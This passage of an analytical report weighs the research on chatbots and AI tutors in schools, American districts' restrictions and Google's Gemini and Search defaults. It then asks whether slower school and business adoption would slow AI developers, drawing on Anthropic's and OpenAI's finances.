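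Six to ten months after students started using AI, their homework scores were 18 per cent higher, and they spent about 45 minutes on each assignment, down from 64. But their scores on monthly closed-book exams were 20 per cent lower. Among students who had used AI for at least two years, scores were 24 per cent lower on the high-school entrance exam and 18 per cent lower on the college entrance exam.

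Strömberg and colleagues attribute most of this to students getting AI to do their homework. After more than five months of use, 81 per cent of users finished a typical assignment in under 50 minutes, faster than almost any student without AI, and then did badly in exams. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users got similar exam results. This fits cognitive offloading well, but the researchers caution that homework time may not be the cause. The users who spent longer may have had stricter parents or known better how to learn with a chatbot.

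Losing interest in school might lead a student both to start using AI and to do worse in exams. The researchers reply that only five students in the sample had their scores fall that far in six months without using AI. Losses also rose with use, from 5 per cent among students who reported at most an hour a week to 30 per cent among those who reported five hours or more.

The size of the effect is harder to believe. In mathematics it is 0.84 standard deviations, while a review of randomised education trials in poorer countries found a median effect on test scores of 0.10. The missing homework is also only 5 or 6 per cent of weekly study time. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that homework teaches more per hour than other study, and that these students probably offloaded other schoolwork as well.

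The start dates are also uncertain, because students reported them from memory, although teachers told them to check the registration date in the app. By one estimate, students who gave October 2022 as their first month had seen their exam scores fall by roughly a quarter by early 2023. But ChatGPT didn't open to the public until 30 November 2022, and Doubao appeared in August 2023. Some students may have had an earlier tool, but if they started later than they said, AI can't explain a fall that came before they used it. The two-year results also depend on students who said they had started by mid-2023, when few of their classmates had.

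The finding of a loss is credible because it matches the Turkish experiment and the loss grows with use. But the 20 per cent figure isn't reliable enough for schools elsewhere to plan around until a study in another place, with better records of when students began using AI, finds the same.

### Where an AI tutor helped

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports one favourable school trial, of a World Bank after-school English programme in Benin City, Nigeria, in June and July 2024. The students were in their first year of senior secondary school and typically aged 15. A lottery assigned volunteers from nine public schools, 657 to the programme and 671 to a comparison group. Those in the programme could attend twelve 90-minute sessions, where they worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4. The lesson guides included instructions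 for making Copilot act as a tutor, and a teacher walked round the room to keep students on task.

The programme group scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English on a pencil-and-paper test at the end. It also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the schools' own English exam, which covered material from outside the programme. De Simone and colleagues equate the programme's overall gains with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling there. Students who already did well and those from better-off homes gained more than their peers.

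The comparison group got no extra sessions, so at the average attendance of 72 per cent, the programme group had about 13 more hours of supervised English. Thirteen hours with a teacher and a textbook would probably have produced some of the gain. Only 64 per cent of the programme group and 50 per cent of the comparison group took the final test. The researchers calculated how much this could have distorted the result and still found a gain. Without the largest school, however, the effect on the overall test, which also covered digital skills and AI, fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

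De Simone and colleagues also predict a gain of 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations from a full school year. They assume that each extra session would add as much as the sessions in the trial did. A six-week programme is too short to establish that, and no ordinary school programme comes close to such gains.

At Harvard, the physicist Gregory Kestin and colleagues compared an AI tutor with good teaching, a harder test. Their trial had 194 students in an introductory physics course, most in their second year, according to Liang's *AI tutoring outperforms active learning*. Each student studied one topic at home with a tutor built on GPT-4 and another in a class that used active learning, where students solve problems together instead of listening to a lecture. On tests straight after the lessons, students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, a difference of about 0.63 standard deviations,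 and took less time.

Harvard undergraduates who have chosen a science course are more likely to use an AI tutor as intended than 14-year-olds with homework due. Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) reported that Kestin's team would use AI to introduce material before class and keep class time for harder problems and group projects.

Other trials help show which features matter. In Ghana, students who used an AI maths tutor on a phone for an hour a week gained 0.36 standard deviations more than students without it, according to a 2024 study that De Simone and colleagues cite. In ten high schools in Taipei, students on a five-month programming course scored 0.15 standard deviations higher in the exam when an algorithm chose problems of suitable difficulty for each student, according to Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*. But The Hechinger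 Report notes that both groups used the same AI tutor, so the trial shows the value of choosing problems well but not whether students learn more with an AI tutor than without one.

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) studied AI help within a maths practice program. The help made students more likely to answer correctly on their next attempt after a mistake. On a later test, the best version, which also required students to get three answers right in a row, produced only marginally significant gains. UMass Amherst's *One Class Used AI, One Didn't. Their Exam Scores Were the Same* describes an economics class at the university in which 29 students were encouraged to use AI and a parallel section was taught without it. The AI group felt more engaged and confident, but its exam scores were no higher. With so few students, the comparison could have detected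 only a large gain or loss.

### What happens when researchers average the studies

A meta-analysis converts the results of many studies to a common scale, usually standard deviations, and takes a weighted average. The essay in Common Dreams cites one from 2026 that covered 35 studies and found moderate gains. It also cites a review of 67 studies in higher education, which found that students did better when teachers used AI in carefully structured lessons built around investigating a question.

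This kind of average depends on what each study measured. The Turkish chatbot would enter a meta-analysis as a gain of 0.48 standard deviations if the measure were the practice problems, but as a loss of 0.19 if it were the exam. The guarded tutor would enter as a gain of 1.26 on the practice problems or roughly zero on the exam. A "moderate gain" across 35 studies could therefore mean that students learned more, or that many of the researchers graded work that students did with access to AI.

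According to the essay, neither review shows lasting, independent learning, and good teaching without AI might have achieved as much. This objection applies especially to the 67 studies. If results were better where teachers planned the lessons carefully, the planning may have caused the improvement. To separate the effect of planning from that of AI, researchers would need classes that got the same careful lessons without AI.

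### Results from older models

The Turkish, Nigerian and Harvard trials all used GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since replaced, and the Chinese records stop in June 2025. How much this matters depends on whether students did worse because the chatbot was wrong or because they let it do their work.

When the Turkish researchers asked GPT-4 for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51 per cent of the time. They then compared problems it usually got wrong with problems it usually got right. By their estimates, a plain chatbot that never made a mistake would have raised practice scores by about 36 points instead of 14. The exam loss would have shrunk much less, from 5.4 points to 3.5, though the true value of that last figure could be anything from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 2. Still, Bastani and colleagues concluded that students suffered mainly from using the chatbot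 as a crutch, and a more accurate model would work better as one.

A 2026 meta-analysis, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, found no significant difference between studies that used ChatGPT-3.5 and those that used ChatGPT-4, possibly because the coursework rarely needed the stronger model. In China, the exam loss after five months of use fell from about 25 per cent in early 2023 to 16 per cent in June 2025, while the models improved greatly. Strömberg and colleagues suspect that students or teachers adapted, but the dates for the early figure are doubtful.

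Newer models would probably explain a physics problem better than GPT-4 did, so the favourable results for AI tutors may understate how well a good one can now teach. The evidence against plain chatbots still seems to hold, because a stronger model can do more of a student's homework. Both of these are guesses that a new trial would need to test.

### "Not yet", "only with a tutor" and "only when older"

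People who want schools to adopt AI slowly can mean different policies. A school could keep students from using AI until there is better evidence, let them start now but only with a tool that withholds answers, or set a minimum age. The studies have different implications for each policy.

Waiting for evidence makes sense where the teaching is already good and the tool is a general chatbot. Students lose more by waiting where they would otherwise get very little teaching. De Simone and colleagues note that about 70 per cent of ten-year-olds in low- and middle-income countries can't read and understand a simple text. At a school in Benin City that can't hire enough teachers, students who don't get an AI session may not get any session at all.

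The Chinese results are a weaker argument for waiting than they seem. The students lost ground by using chatbots they chose themselves, largely on homework, and their schools hadn't adopted any AI. A school that declined to buy AI would have had the same losses. To prevent them, it would have to change the homework, for example by moving practice into supervised lessons or following it with a short closed-book quiz. Townhall called the study less an indictment of AI than of how students tend to use it, but that distinction helps a school only if it can get students to use AI differently.

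The evidence for tutor designs comes from randomised trials, which makes it stronger than the evidence for waiting or for an age limit. But the trials were supervised in ways that a school might not copy. In Turkey, a teacher and another member of staff watched each class to stop students opening other programs. At home, a student who dislikes hints can get the answer from a free chatbot. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* suggests that the losses from such uncontrolled use could far exceed the gains from the bank's own controlled programmes.

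Estonia's experience with its purpose-built version of ChatGPT supports the same conclusion. After a year, 44 per cent of teachers said it had helped them move from delivering knowledge towards developing critical thinking. Students were less keen. Brookings reports a net promoter score of −27.5 (the percentage of users who would recommend the tool minus the percentage who would put others off). Some worried that getting answers faster gave them less practice in communicating and solving problems together.

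An age limit has the least direct evidence. Strömberg and colleagues found that exam scores fell by 24 per cent in grades 7 to 9 and by 17 per cent in grades 10 to 12. Teachers told the researchers that older students had more supervised work and stricter limits on AI, so age may not explain the difference. The drop among older students was still large. Scores fell by 24 per cent among high achievers and 16 per cent among low achievers, which counts against the idea that students are safe once they have the basics.

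The trial in Ghana included children from third grade up, but most of the research described here tested teenagers or university students. The case for keeping the youngest children away from chatbots therefore rests mainly on what researchers know about learning in general. Children in the earliest grades are still learning to read and to keep trying when something is hard, as Weber argues, and they have no earlier skill to fall back on if a chatbot does the work for them. That is a good reason for caution with six-year-olds, but it doesn't settle whether a district should set the cutoff at third grade, as Weber would, or after eighth, as New York has.

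Many of these policies exempt teachers, and the evidence on teachers' use of AI is mixed. In a 2024 American trial cited by De Simone and colleagues, students were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic if their human tutors got suggestions from an AI assistant. Sungu later ran an experiment with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students in a chain of Turkish private schools. The unpublished draft is titled "Generative AI Can Harm Teaching", according to FutureEd, a think tank. Sungu thinks teachers may have used AI to produce homework and lesson plans with little input of their own.

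Together, the studies support keeping plain chatbots out of practice and homework more strongly than they support a general delay. A school without staff to supervise has good reason to wait, but one with such staff could reasonably try a guarded tutor now with older students, provided that it tests them without the tutor.

### Comparing early schools with late ones

None of these studies compares schools that adopted AI early with schools that adopted it late. The Turkish study compared classes in one school, and the Nigerian and Chinese studies compared students. These comparisons can show what happens to students who use AI, but not whether students are better off if their school starts in 2026 or in 2028, which is the question in the debate over pace.

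Comparing districts that adopted AI early with those that waited wouldn't show whether waiting is better for students, because the early districts may have more money, keener teachers or more ambitious parents, and their students might do better with or without AI. A lottery would remove this problem. A group of schools would all agree to adopt a guarded AI tutor, and half of them, chosen at random, would start now while the rest started in two years. Researchers would follow the students who were in seventh grade at the start and give them all the same exam, without AI, at the beginning, after two years and after four.

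The exam after two years would show whether the tutor had helped so far. The exam after four years would matter more for judging pace, because by then both groups would have had the tutor. If the early students were still ahead, waiting would have set the others back. If they were behind, the early start would have done lasting harm. If the groups were level, the late schools would have lost nothing by waiting, and might have saved money or bought a better tool.

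The trial would have to be large. Students in the same school tend to resemble one another, so researchers learn less from testing 100 students in one school than from testing one student in each of 100 schools. The usual correction multiplies the required number of students by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number tested in each school and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between schools. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations requires about 400 students in each group if their scores are independent. With 100 students per school and a ρ of 0.15, each group needs about 6,340 students, or 64 schools. Adjusting for earlier scores could reduce ρ to perhaps 0.05, and 24 schools in each group would then be enough.

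A big city could do much of this alone. New York could choose the schools for its high-school pilots by lottery among those that volunteer. Researchers would also have to ask students in both groups which AI tools they use at home. If students in the later group spent the two years getting homework answers from free chatbots, the trial would still measure the effect of the school's decision, but not how those students would have done without AI.

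## How much control schools have over the pace

New York City could hold a lottery to decide which high schools get AI first, but it couldn't control whether students use chatbots at home. It also has limited control over the AI that companies add to software its schools already use.

American school authorities took very different approaches in 2026:

| Authority | What the policy covers | What it leaves open | End date |
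|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Students' use of generative AI from preschool to eighth grade, and companion chatbots in every grade | AI lessons and small pilots in high school, and some uses by teachers | End of the 2026–27 school year |
| Los Angeles | Students' use of generative AI in all grades, on school devices and for schoolwork | Lessons about AI | End of the 2026–27 school year |
| Florida's board of education | Generative AI learning tools, which it wants students to use only if their families opt in | Each district's choice of tools | None stated |
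| Alabama | Lessons on computing and online safety, starting in kindergarten | Use of AI when students are older | None stated |

### Blocks on school devices

In January 2023, about five weeks after ChatGPT was released, New York City blocked it on school devices and networks, partly because officials feared cheating. David Banks, then the schools chancellor, dropped the ban that May. Noelle Ellerson Ng of the School Superintendents Association said that even with such a block, a school is "only one personal device away" from having AI in its classrooms, according to a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *A broader look at AI and schools*.

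New York State approved a ban on students' phones in schools in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *AI banned for elementary, middle school students in NYC* (2026). Students can therefore no longer easily get round the school's block during a lesson. But a student who attends for six and a half hours a day, 180 days a year, spends only about a fifth of her waking hours at school.

Los Angeles blocks generative AI on student devices in every grade while officials write a longer-term policy. In June it had already banned devices for students below second grade, which keeps the youngest children away from AI in any school software, including products a filter might miss.

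The block on older students' devices has had gaps. On 13 November, two parents gave a school board committee evidence that some students could still use apps the district meant to block, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAUSD blocks Google AI, despite tech giant’s move to pressure schools* (2026). District staff didn't dispute that the blocking was unfinished. They also have no direct control over devices students own.

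### Grade limits and small pilots

New York's moratorium began when students returned on 10 September and covers nearly 600,000 students, about two-thirds of the total. It applies to "all software that uses student-facing generative AI", so it includes AI that a company has added to a reading or maths program. The city expects to disable or discontinue the AI components of more than 38 programs it used to allow, according to Our Town Downtown's *School Is Back in Session With New AI Limitations*.

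A school can easily apply a grade limit because it knows every student's grade. But the limit treats a tutor that gives hints the same as a chatbot that writes the essay. The scope of New York's exceptions is also unclear. Gould (2026), in *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*, reported that students with disabilities and students learning English could continue to use assistive technology. She listed this exception alongside the city's new limits on laptops and tablets, so it may not cover a translator that runs on generative AI.

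Teachers may use approved AI tools to plan lessons, translate and draft messages. They may not use AI to grade work, monitor behaviour, counsel students or help decide who graduates, according to Complex's *NYC Bans Generative AI for Pre-K Through 8th Grade Students*.

High school students get two 45-minute lessons about AI each year, and some can join one of five pilots. ConsumerAffairs' *New York City is putting the brakes on AI* gives the limits on each pilot. The last column shows these limits in hours, assuming a 36-week school year, an 18-week semester and 45-minute periods.

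| Program | What students do with it | Limit | Most hours in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quill | Read closely and support claims with evidence | 15 minutes a week | 9 |
| Edia | Get step-by-step coaching in maths | 20 minutes a week | 12 |
| Brisk Teaching | Practise with texts or videos that the teacher chose | 20 minutes, twice a week | 24 |
| Playlab | Use apps made for a particular assignment and check their output | Two assignments per marking period | No limit in hours |
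| Intel AI-Ready Schools | Develop an AI solution to a local problem over a semester | One period a week | About 14 |

A trained educator must supervise the students directly, and no school can run pilots in more than five classes. At most 50,000 students can take part, roughly one in six of the city's high-schoolers. These limits give the city close control but make it harder to learn much from the pilots. The Nigerian students whose English improved attended about 13 hours of sessions in six weeks, more than a New York student could spend on Quill in a year.

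The city has set up a coalition of students, parents, educators, union partners and experts to evaluate the moratorium and pilots and publish recommendations. Measuring any effect on learning would require giving the same tests to classes that use the tools and similar classes that don't.

### Asking parents, and teaching in stages

In September Florida's state board of education called on districts to let families choose whether to "opt in" to generative AI learning tools, Klein reported. A school treats parents who don't reply as refusing under an opt-in rule and as consenting under an opt-out rule, so the choice of rule can matter a great deal where many parents never return the form.

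Annie Chestnut Tutor and Jonathan Butcher of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, want states to require families' consent for AI use in schools. They wrote in the Times Leader that schools should offer an alternative to families who refuse. If 95 per cent of families agreed and each decided independently, about four in five classes of 30 would still have at least one family that refused, so teachers would need an alternative in most classes. Some teachers would probably drop the AI activity rather than plan two lessons, so families who had agreed would lose it too.

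Alabama's approach controls the order in which children learn about technology. Jennifer Weber said in an interview reported by Townhall that the state's schools first teach what the internet is and which information is private, and introduce AI later. This can prepare children for chatbots they use at home, which blocking chatbots on school laptops can't do. But it doesn't stop children from using chatbots before the lessons cover AI.

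Districts can also use their control to move faster, though teachers and students affect how quickly a tool spreads. Louisa County in Virginia bought SchoolAI, a platform for lesson planning and student work, for 500 teaching staff and 5,200 students, according to WVTF's *The majority of American teens use AI for school* (2025). Three years into the county's adoption of AI, many teachers still didn't use it, and one said students hesitated when she asked them to because they thought it was cheating.

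### Students' use at home

Tutor and Butcher cite recent polls in which 75 per cent of parents supported pausing AI in schools, while 73 per cent of respondents said children already used it for schoolwork. If the same people answered both questions, at least 48 per cent gave both answers. The two answers are compatible, since a parent may want school to be the one place where a child works without a chatbot. But Tutor and Butcher don't name the pollsters or give the questions, so it isn't clear whether the parents wanted a ban or just a delay in buying new tools.

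Other surveys also found widespread use. In autumn 2025 the College Board, which runs the SAT, found that most high school students used generative AI for schoolwork even though nearly half of schools restricted it. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, found that 86 per cent of students had used AI in the 2024–25 school year. That figure includes personal use, so it overstates how many used it for school. Neither survey shows how much more students would have used AI without restrictions, and both predate the moratoriums of 2026.

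A school can still influence homework by choosing how much it counts towards the grade. Suppose a student would score 70 on both homework and exams without AI, and that a chatbot raises her homework score by 18 per cent and lowers her exam score by 20 per cent, as Strömberg and colleagues estimated in China. If homework counts for 60 per cent of the grade, using the chatbot raises her overall mark from 70 to 72. If it counts for 20 per cent, her mark falls to 61. The chatbot lowers her overall mark whenever homework counts for less than about 53 per cent. She may use it anyway, because she sees the higher homework score at once and the lower exam score months later.

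At Brown University, an instructor who suspected that students were using AI moved an exam from take-home to in-person. The average fell from 96 to 48 per cent, according to an essay in Savage Minds. AI probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since students at home may also have had more time and their notes. The supervised exam still gave the instructor a better idea of what students could do alone. But supervised exams can't easily replace research projects or long essays, and supervised writing takes time from other lessons.

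Changing assessment reaches further than the other methods because it affects what students gain from using AI at home, and nobody has to monitor them. A school can also do it without a software company's permission.

### What Google changed

Many schools can't keep AI out by not buying it, because companies add it to products that schools already have. Google is the largest supplier of technology to American schools, through cheap Chromebook laptops and Google Classroom, where teachers assign and collect work. In 2025 the company opened its Gemini chatbot app to school accounts for students under 18, according to TechRadar's *Google rolls out Gemini for schools and students*.

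Gemini inside Google Classroom was a separate service. In March 2026, Google still limited it to users aged 18 and over, according to *Manage access to Gemini in Classroom*, a help page for administrators. From 10 August, Google made it available to students of all ages whose administrators had already given them access to Gemini. The setting was on by default but, according to a later version of the help page, would stay off wherever an administrator had already turned it off for under-18s.

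The August change therefore didn't put Gemini into every school, although some reports implied that it did. But a district that had approved one Gemini product could find that its students had another. Common Sense Media objected in *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools* that this approach "defaults to adoption, rather than permission". Google replied that it had announced the change in June and that administrators could turn the service off. Education Week (2026) reported that Michael Martin, a high school principal in Ohio, learned of the change from a news story.

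On 3 November Chris Phillips, Google's vice president for education, announced in *Designing responsible AI for learning* (2026) that the company would reverse the default. Gemini, Gemini Notebook, Gemini in Classroom and Google Search will be "entirely off" for school students' accounts until administrators turn them on, according to the notice quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools*. Google plans to make the change in early 2027.

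Phillips didn't explain in the post what this meant for a school that rejects AI. Goldstein and Singer's *Google will turn off search for schools in US that reject AI* reports that Google later told reporters Search and AI were "deeply integrated". A school can turn on Search and leave the Gemini products off, but Google doesn't offer it Search without AI. Diario TI's *Escuelas que rechacen la IA de Google perderán también el buscador* describes the two versions of Search that schools will be able to choose between. One has AI functions, including AI Overviews, which are summaries that appear with search results. The other replaces these functions with Guided Learning, which asks students questions and breaks problems into steps.

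When a feature is off by default, a school can normally delay it by doing nothing. Here, a district that does nothing will lose Google Search, so its administrators have a strong reason to turn Search on and accept the AI. The notice gives districts real control over Gemini but much less over AI in Search. Guided Learning may be better than a ready-made answer, though Common Sense Media's reviewers found that an earlier version could still complete assignments, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Introduces Big Change For Students*.

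Tracy Pizzo, a former Google employee, has a theory that Google won't separate Search from AI because doing so could weaken its defense against antitrust claims. Online publishers had sued Google under antitrust law over AI Overviews, and she said a judge dismissed the cases after deciding that Search and AI were one product. An off switch for schools would be evidence that Google can separate them. *Why is Google cutting off Search from AI-free schools?*, by Carrillo, reports that antitrust experts were not fully convinced by this theory but would not dismiss it. If Pizzo is right, schools are asking Google to risk far more than its income from education.

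### Hiding the AI that Google won't remove

Some districts had already worked around the problem. Fairfax County in Virginia, the ninth-largest district in the country, wrote a browser plug-in that hides AI-generated answers in students' search results. Niles Community Schools in Michigan built a similar Chrome extension and published it free, with instructions for installing it across a district and preventing students from turning it off. Rubin reported in *Google Says Schools Can’t Have Search Without AI* that the filtering company Securly began selling a block on AI Overviews the day after Google's announcement.

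Los Angeles blocked AI Overviews with a filter from a company it hasn't named. Parents complained about them at the committee meeting on Friday 13 November, and by Monday the summaries had disappeared from school devices, according to Ortutay, Gecker and Mumphrey in *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI*. The district had already disabled AI Mode, which lets users have longer exchanges with Google's AI. It did not publicly announce the new block.

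With these filters, a district can have Google Search without visible AI summaries, at least for now. From 2027 it could in principle turn Search on and keep hiding the AI with a filter. But the plug-ins depend on how Google builds its results page, and the Niles instructions warn that Google changes the page often. Nick Melvoin, a Los Angeles school board member, told the Los Angeles Times that nobody knew whether the block was "a fix for a day, a week or indefinitely". He also worried that if the district explained how the block worked, Google might find a way round it.

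Small districts may lack the staff to build such tools, as Yvette Renteria of Common Sense Media warned in Black Enterprise's *Google Faces Backlash Over AI Restrictions In Schools* (2026). The free extension from Niles reduces that problem, since one district can write the code for many others. But someone still has to install it, check it whenever Google changes its page, and deal with students who get round it.

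### Interests on the schools' side

Schools can have conflicts of interest too. Their primary interest is in what students learn, but officials may also want to save money, look modern or stay on good terms with a generous company.

California State University agreed to pay OpenAI $16.9 million for ChatGPT access for about half a million students and staff, or roughly $34 a person. The university doesn't earn more when students use ChatGPT more, but administrators have a reason to defend the purchase, because low use would make it look like a waste of money. That could make them slow to notice harm or to end the contract.

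Savage Minds mentions partnerships between Anthropic and Dartmouth College and between Google and Barnard College, and accuses university managers of caring more about revenue and costs than teaching. The essay doesn't give the terms of these deals, which would help show how serious any conflict of interest is. A college that gets research money or free software may lose it if its own evaluation is critical, while one that pays the ordinary price is simply a customer.

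The American Federation of Teachers, a national union, is working with Microsoft on a safety and privacy standard for AI in schools. Its stated aim is legally enforceable protection for students, families and educators. Melissa Henson criticised Microsoft's part in this and warned in Townhall that a standard could become a "permission slip" for products that protect student data but weaken learning. Separately, in July 2025 the union and its New York City branch, the United Federation of Teachers, announced a $23 million academy to train teachers in AI, with money from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

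A union has good reasons to want training for its members and a say in safety rules. But a union that depends on AI companies to pay for its training also has an interest in schools continuing to use AI. This could matter in New York if the local union is among the "union partners" on the coalition evaluating the moratorium, because it would be advising on how quickly schools should adopt a technology sold by the companies that fund its academy.

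These conflicts are milder than those inside an AI company. A superintendent doesn't normally hold shares that rise when students use a chatbot, and in many districts voters can replace the school board. Companies also profit from caution. Securly sells the filters that cautious districts need, and the search company DuckDuckGo, which told schools they don't need AI to search the web, would gain if schools left Google. A district could deal with all of these interests by disclosing gifts and partnerships and keeping anyone with a financial tie to a product off the panel that evaluates it.

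### Buying together

New York and Los Angeles, the two largest American school districts, have about 1.4 million students between them. Google says 150 million students and teachers worldwide use Classroom, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Will Cut Off Search Access For Students* (2026), so the two districts account for less than 1 per cent of its users. Google still reversed its default on Gemini within three months of the August change and about two months after both cities announced their restrictions, saying it was responding to feedback from educators. Bad publicity may have mattered more than the risk of losing two customers.

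By early December, Google still had not offered schools a search engine without AI, despite that publicity and later criticism. Senator Ed Markey asked Google to reverse the policy, and more than 540 of its employees and contractors signed a petition for an AI-free version. New York may have more power over smaller suppliers. A company that earns much of its income from the city has a strong reason to provide an off switch for AI if it would otherwise lose the contract.

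A district can bargain better if it can switch to another supplier. Rubin cites a New York Times report that New York, Los Angeles and Chicago are considering other search engines. Replacing a search engine is fairly easy, but replacing Chromebooks and Google Classroom would mean buying new devices, moving files and retraining teachers. Henson quotes a 2020 Google presentation about winning users early: "you get that loyalty early, and potentially for life". Districts could protect themselves by demanding contracts that require notice before a new AI feature appears, keep it off until someone approves it and let the district leave without losing its files.

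Districts that negotiate together can offer a supplier more money in return for such terms, and they pay the lawyers only once. Schools in six German states can already use a joint contract of this kind. The states awarded the company IONOS a four-year framework contract for a cloud service built on open-source software from Nextcloud, according to It's FOSS's *Schools That Say No to Google’s AI Will Be Saying Goodbye*. The tender specifically mentioned the freedom to change providers. No school has to use the service. The contract is for cloud software, though, and wouldn't by itself give a school an AI-free search engine.

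California's community colleges want to run their own AI. In November 2026 they asked the state for $21 million to build a computing network as a cheaper alternative to commercial suppliers, Savage Minds reports. The colleges have about two million students, so the network would cost roughly $10 per student, before running costs. The colleges could decide which models to offer, when to replace them and what data to keep. They could also bargain better with commercial suppliers, who would have to compete with something students could already use.

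The money wouldn't make the colleges independent of AI developers. At 2025 prices, $21 million would buy at most about 670 H100 chips, with nothing left for buildings, power or staff. OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs to train GPT-6 Astra. The colleges would almost certainly have to run models that others had trained. They could keep an older model for years if it suited their courses, but to get a better one they would have to wait for a developer to release it on terms that let them run it themselves.

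## Whether slower adoption would slow AI development or make it safer

Community colleges that run their own models still depend on developers to produce better ones. Slower adoption could slow development only if customers also influence developers. Customers could do so through the money they pay, the data their use produces, or their growing dependence on AI, which could make later limits harder to impose.

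The money is the easiest to measure. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe a loop in which better models raise economic output, and the extra output pays for more chips and data, which produce better models. They measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by 1 per cent, and multiply the elasticities to get the strength of the loop. Nobody has published good estimates of the two elasticities that link revenue to progress, so the figures in this example are invented. If a 1 per cent fall in revenue cut a developer's research budget by 0.5 per cent, and a 1 per cent cut in the budget slowed progress by 0.5 per cent, a 10 per cent fall in revenue would slow progress by 2.5 per cent.

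OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, argues that more computing power brings in more revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI shows clear compute and revenue scaling to soothe investor worries*. That doesn't show how much less OpenAI would build if customers paid less.

### What schools pay

California State University's first contract with OpenAI was for $16.9 million over 18 months. Local News Matters (2026) reports that the university has since renewed it for three years at $13 million a year, and that it is OpenAI's largest partnership in higher education. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reported that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. At that rate, OpenAI would spend $16.9 million in about three hours.

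Schools as a whole pay much more. States Newsroom's *Schools spend billions on AI* (2026) cites an estimate by Grand View Research, a market research company, that AI in education brought in about $2.5 billion in the United States in 2025. Much of that goes to companies that sell classroom software and don't train frontier models, so it is a generous upper limit on what schools pay frontier developers. At Cal State's new price of about $24 a year for each student and employee, subscriptions for all of the roughly 50 million pupils in American public schools would cost $1.2 billion a year.

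The table compares these sums with OpenAI's planned compute spending and Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. At that rate, it would take in about $68 billion a year.

| School spending in a year | Share of Anthropic's revenue | Share of OpenAI's compute spending |
|---|---|---|
| Cal State's renewed contract, $13 million | 0.02% | 0.03% |
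| A subscription for every public-school pupil, $1.2 billion | 1.8% | 2.4% |
| The whole US market for AI in education, $2.5 billion | 3.7% | 5% |

If the whole $2.5 billion had gone to Anthropic and then disappeared, Anthropic's progress would slow by about 0.9 per cent under the invented elasticities, or a little over three days a year. Schools may be worth more to a developer than they pay, because students who get used to one chatbot may later choose it at work. Even so, a school boycott would have very little effect on the pace of research.

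### How far businesses would have to hold back

Businesses matter far more than schools to Anthropic's revenue. Much of its growth comes from companies using Claude to write software and do office work, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. Muppidi and Hirsch reported in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that five customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is about $8.3 billion, more than three times the whole American education market for 2025. Many customers can cut their spending at any time, and by June some companies were looking at cheaper models, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

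Anthropic could absorb a large cut for a while. It had about $132 billion in cash and investments at the end of June, and its November share offering raised $81 billion. The company itself was selling about 97 per cent of the shares, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so it should have roughly $210 billion in all.

The next table estimates how long this money would last if customers paid less. In the third quarter, Anthropic's costs ran at about $70 billion a year, including close to $40 billion for compute (Epoch AI, *The finances of AI*). But Anthropic has ordered much more computing capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic's largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver. Adding Anthropic's current non-compute costs brings the total to about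 $133 billion a year.

| Yearly revenue | Money lasts, at present costs | Money lasts, once the ordered capacity arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at $68 billion | Decades | 3.2 years |
| Falls by a quarter | 11 years | 2.6 years |
| Falls by half | 6 years | 2.1 years |

These figures assume that Anthropic's costs don't fall when customers leave, that it raises no more money and that it cancels no contracts. At present costs, customers could halve their spending and it would still be years before Anthropic had to cut its research. The capacity it has ordered makes it much more vulnerable. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* calculates that annual revenue must grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to cover these commitments. Businesses could therefore put pressure on the training budget just by keeping their spending flat for two or three years. That would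 still be a drastic change, since Anthropic's existing customers were recently spending about nine times as much as a year earlier.

Investors could weaken this pressure or add to it. In 2025 Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion, according to Epoch AI, so investors covered more than half of its costs. They might do so again if they expected growth to return. If they didn't, Anthropic might have to cut back long before it ran out of cash. It could first cancel its deal with SpaceXAI for Nvidia chips, which will cost about $37 billion a year at full delivery. From early 2027, Anthropic can end that deal on 90 days' notice. It has to pay for most of its other computing capacity even if it doesn't use it.

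A fall in customer use could speed up research at first. Anthropic runs its chips as one shared pool and has had more demand than it can serve. Serving customers accounted for at most 27 per cent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, while training, research and internal use accounted for at least 66 per cent. If customers halved their use and Anthropic moved the freed capacity to research, its researchers would have up to a fifth more compute.

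Anthropic's third quarter was a small test of whether slower adoption slows AI development. The company's revenue grew by only 47 per cent, after more than doubling in the second quarter, and it returned to an operating loss (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Yet it spent more on compute in that quarter than in the whole first half of the year. It buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its spending reflects the demand it expected at least a year earlier.

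A slowdown in business adoption would also affect developers unequally. Google and Meta can pay for training with advertising revenue, while Anthropic can't. If businesses everywhere delayed adoption, developers with other income might move ahead.

### Data and dependence

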